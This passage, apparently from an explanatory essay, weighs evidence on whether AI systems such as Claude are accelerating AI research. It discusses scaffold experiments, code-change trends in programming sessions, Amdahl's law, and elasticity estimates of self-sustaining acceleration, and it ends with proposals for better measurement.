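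Running more agents didn't solve the problem of shared failures. On each of 23 of the 55 tasks, a majority of the 30 combinations of model, feedback and random seed failed, and in every round there was at least one task that all 30 failed.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, with 1,211 commits (saved sets of changes) in 23 repositories. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, commits tended to change less code as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools show a similar pattern. In the fitted curves, each commit changes about 77% as much code as the one before it in the AI-assisted sessions, and about 86% as much in the sessions without AI.

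People usually write most of a program first and then make smaller corrections, so this decline needs no special explanation. The amount of code changed is also a poor measure of improvement, because a one-line fix can matter more than a thousand new lines.

The researchers propose a better experiment but haven't run it. It would keep the model fixed and give the agent four scaffolds in turn: one without tools, one that lets it run tests, one that also lets it search the code, and one that lets it write tools and keep them for later rounds. The agent would attempt every task in every round, even tasks it had already solved. The researchers would record the gain per round and pass@*k*.

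If their hypothesis is right, better scaffolds will raise the level at which pass@*k* flattens, and only the scaffold with self-written tools can keep raising that level during a run. If pass@*k* is the same for all four, these scaffolds don't extend what the agent can do. The experiment would test whether retained tools expand what an agent can do, but not whether they make it better at editing.

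### A share of work and a share of progress

At an AI company, a new model is the result of the improvement process, so the test can't hold the model fixed. The closest equivalent to a retained change is a new training method or a better dataset. New models score higher than old ones, but people's ideas and additional computing power also contribute to the rise, so it is still unclear how much AI contributed.

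Claude's 26% share of the research work doesn't measure how much of the progress Claude caused. Suppose a research team completes 74 tasks a month, and Claude then leads another 26 that turn out to be useless. Claude would have led 26% of the work but caused none of the progress. If one of those 26 tasks instead produces a method that halves the cost of training, Claude may have caused most of the month's progress.

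Even useful work may speed up the whole process only a little. If Claude takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

By Amdahl's law, if Claude speeds up the part that takes a fraction *p* = 0.26 of the process's time, the whole process becomes at most 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast, however quickly Claude works. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

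The 1.35 figure applies only if Claude replaces existing work and the 26% is a share of the time that work used to take. If Claude makes it easy to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, the total amount of work changes, so the formula no longer applies.

How much an agent contributes also depends on the kind of task. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that helps people pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Counting the robot's apples overstates its contribution if people could have picked them almost as easily.

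In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) of the RAND Corporation find no systematic reporting on how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. They also know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and argues that the evidence has to come from inside companies.

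Some of that inside evidence is weak. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little information about the risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. That conclusion is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work two months later. Anthropic was assessing its own model, though, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

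### Is AI progress sustaining its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of whether the feedback is strong enough. They multiply three elasticities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- **Return to research.** A 1% increase in research effort makes the methods for training AI about 1% more efficient. This comes from estimates that both roughly triple each year.
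- **Effect of better models on research.** This is the unknown.
- **Effect of better methods on models.** The estimate is 6.5, with ability measured as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The unknown elasticity therefore has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

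For a rough comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or 9%, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold increase. The survey probably overstates the benefit, and research also depends on computing power, so the true figure may well be lower than 9%.

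The conclusion isn't robust, though. If the whole fourfold increase came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which AI methods become ten times as efficient each year rather than three times. If research effort still triples, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the threshold drops to about 7%. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

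Because of these uncertainties, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but they don't rule it out for the near future. They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might become much better at optimising training code without improving nearly as fast at most other work, much as a scaffold can improve on its search tasks but not on other tasks.

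They ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, along with their spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest a randomised trial of how much extra model ability raises research productivity. A company could, for instance, give a new model to randomly chosen research teams while the others keep the old one, give every team the same computing power, and compare how much each team reduces the cost of training. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more cautious about what new data can settle. It welcomes better indicators but notes that experts who disagree about how AI research works may interpret the same numbers differently.
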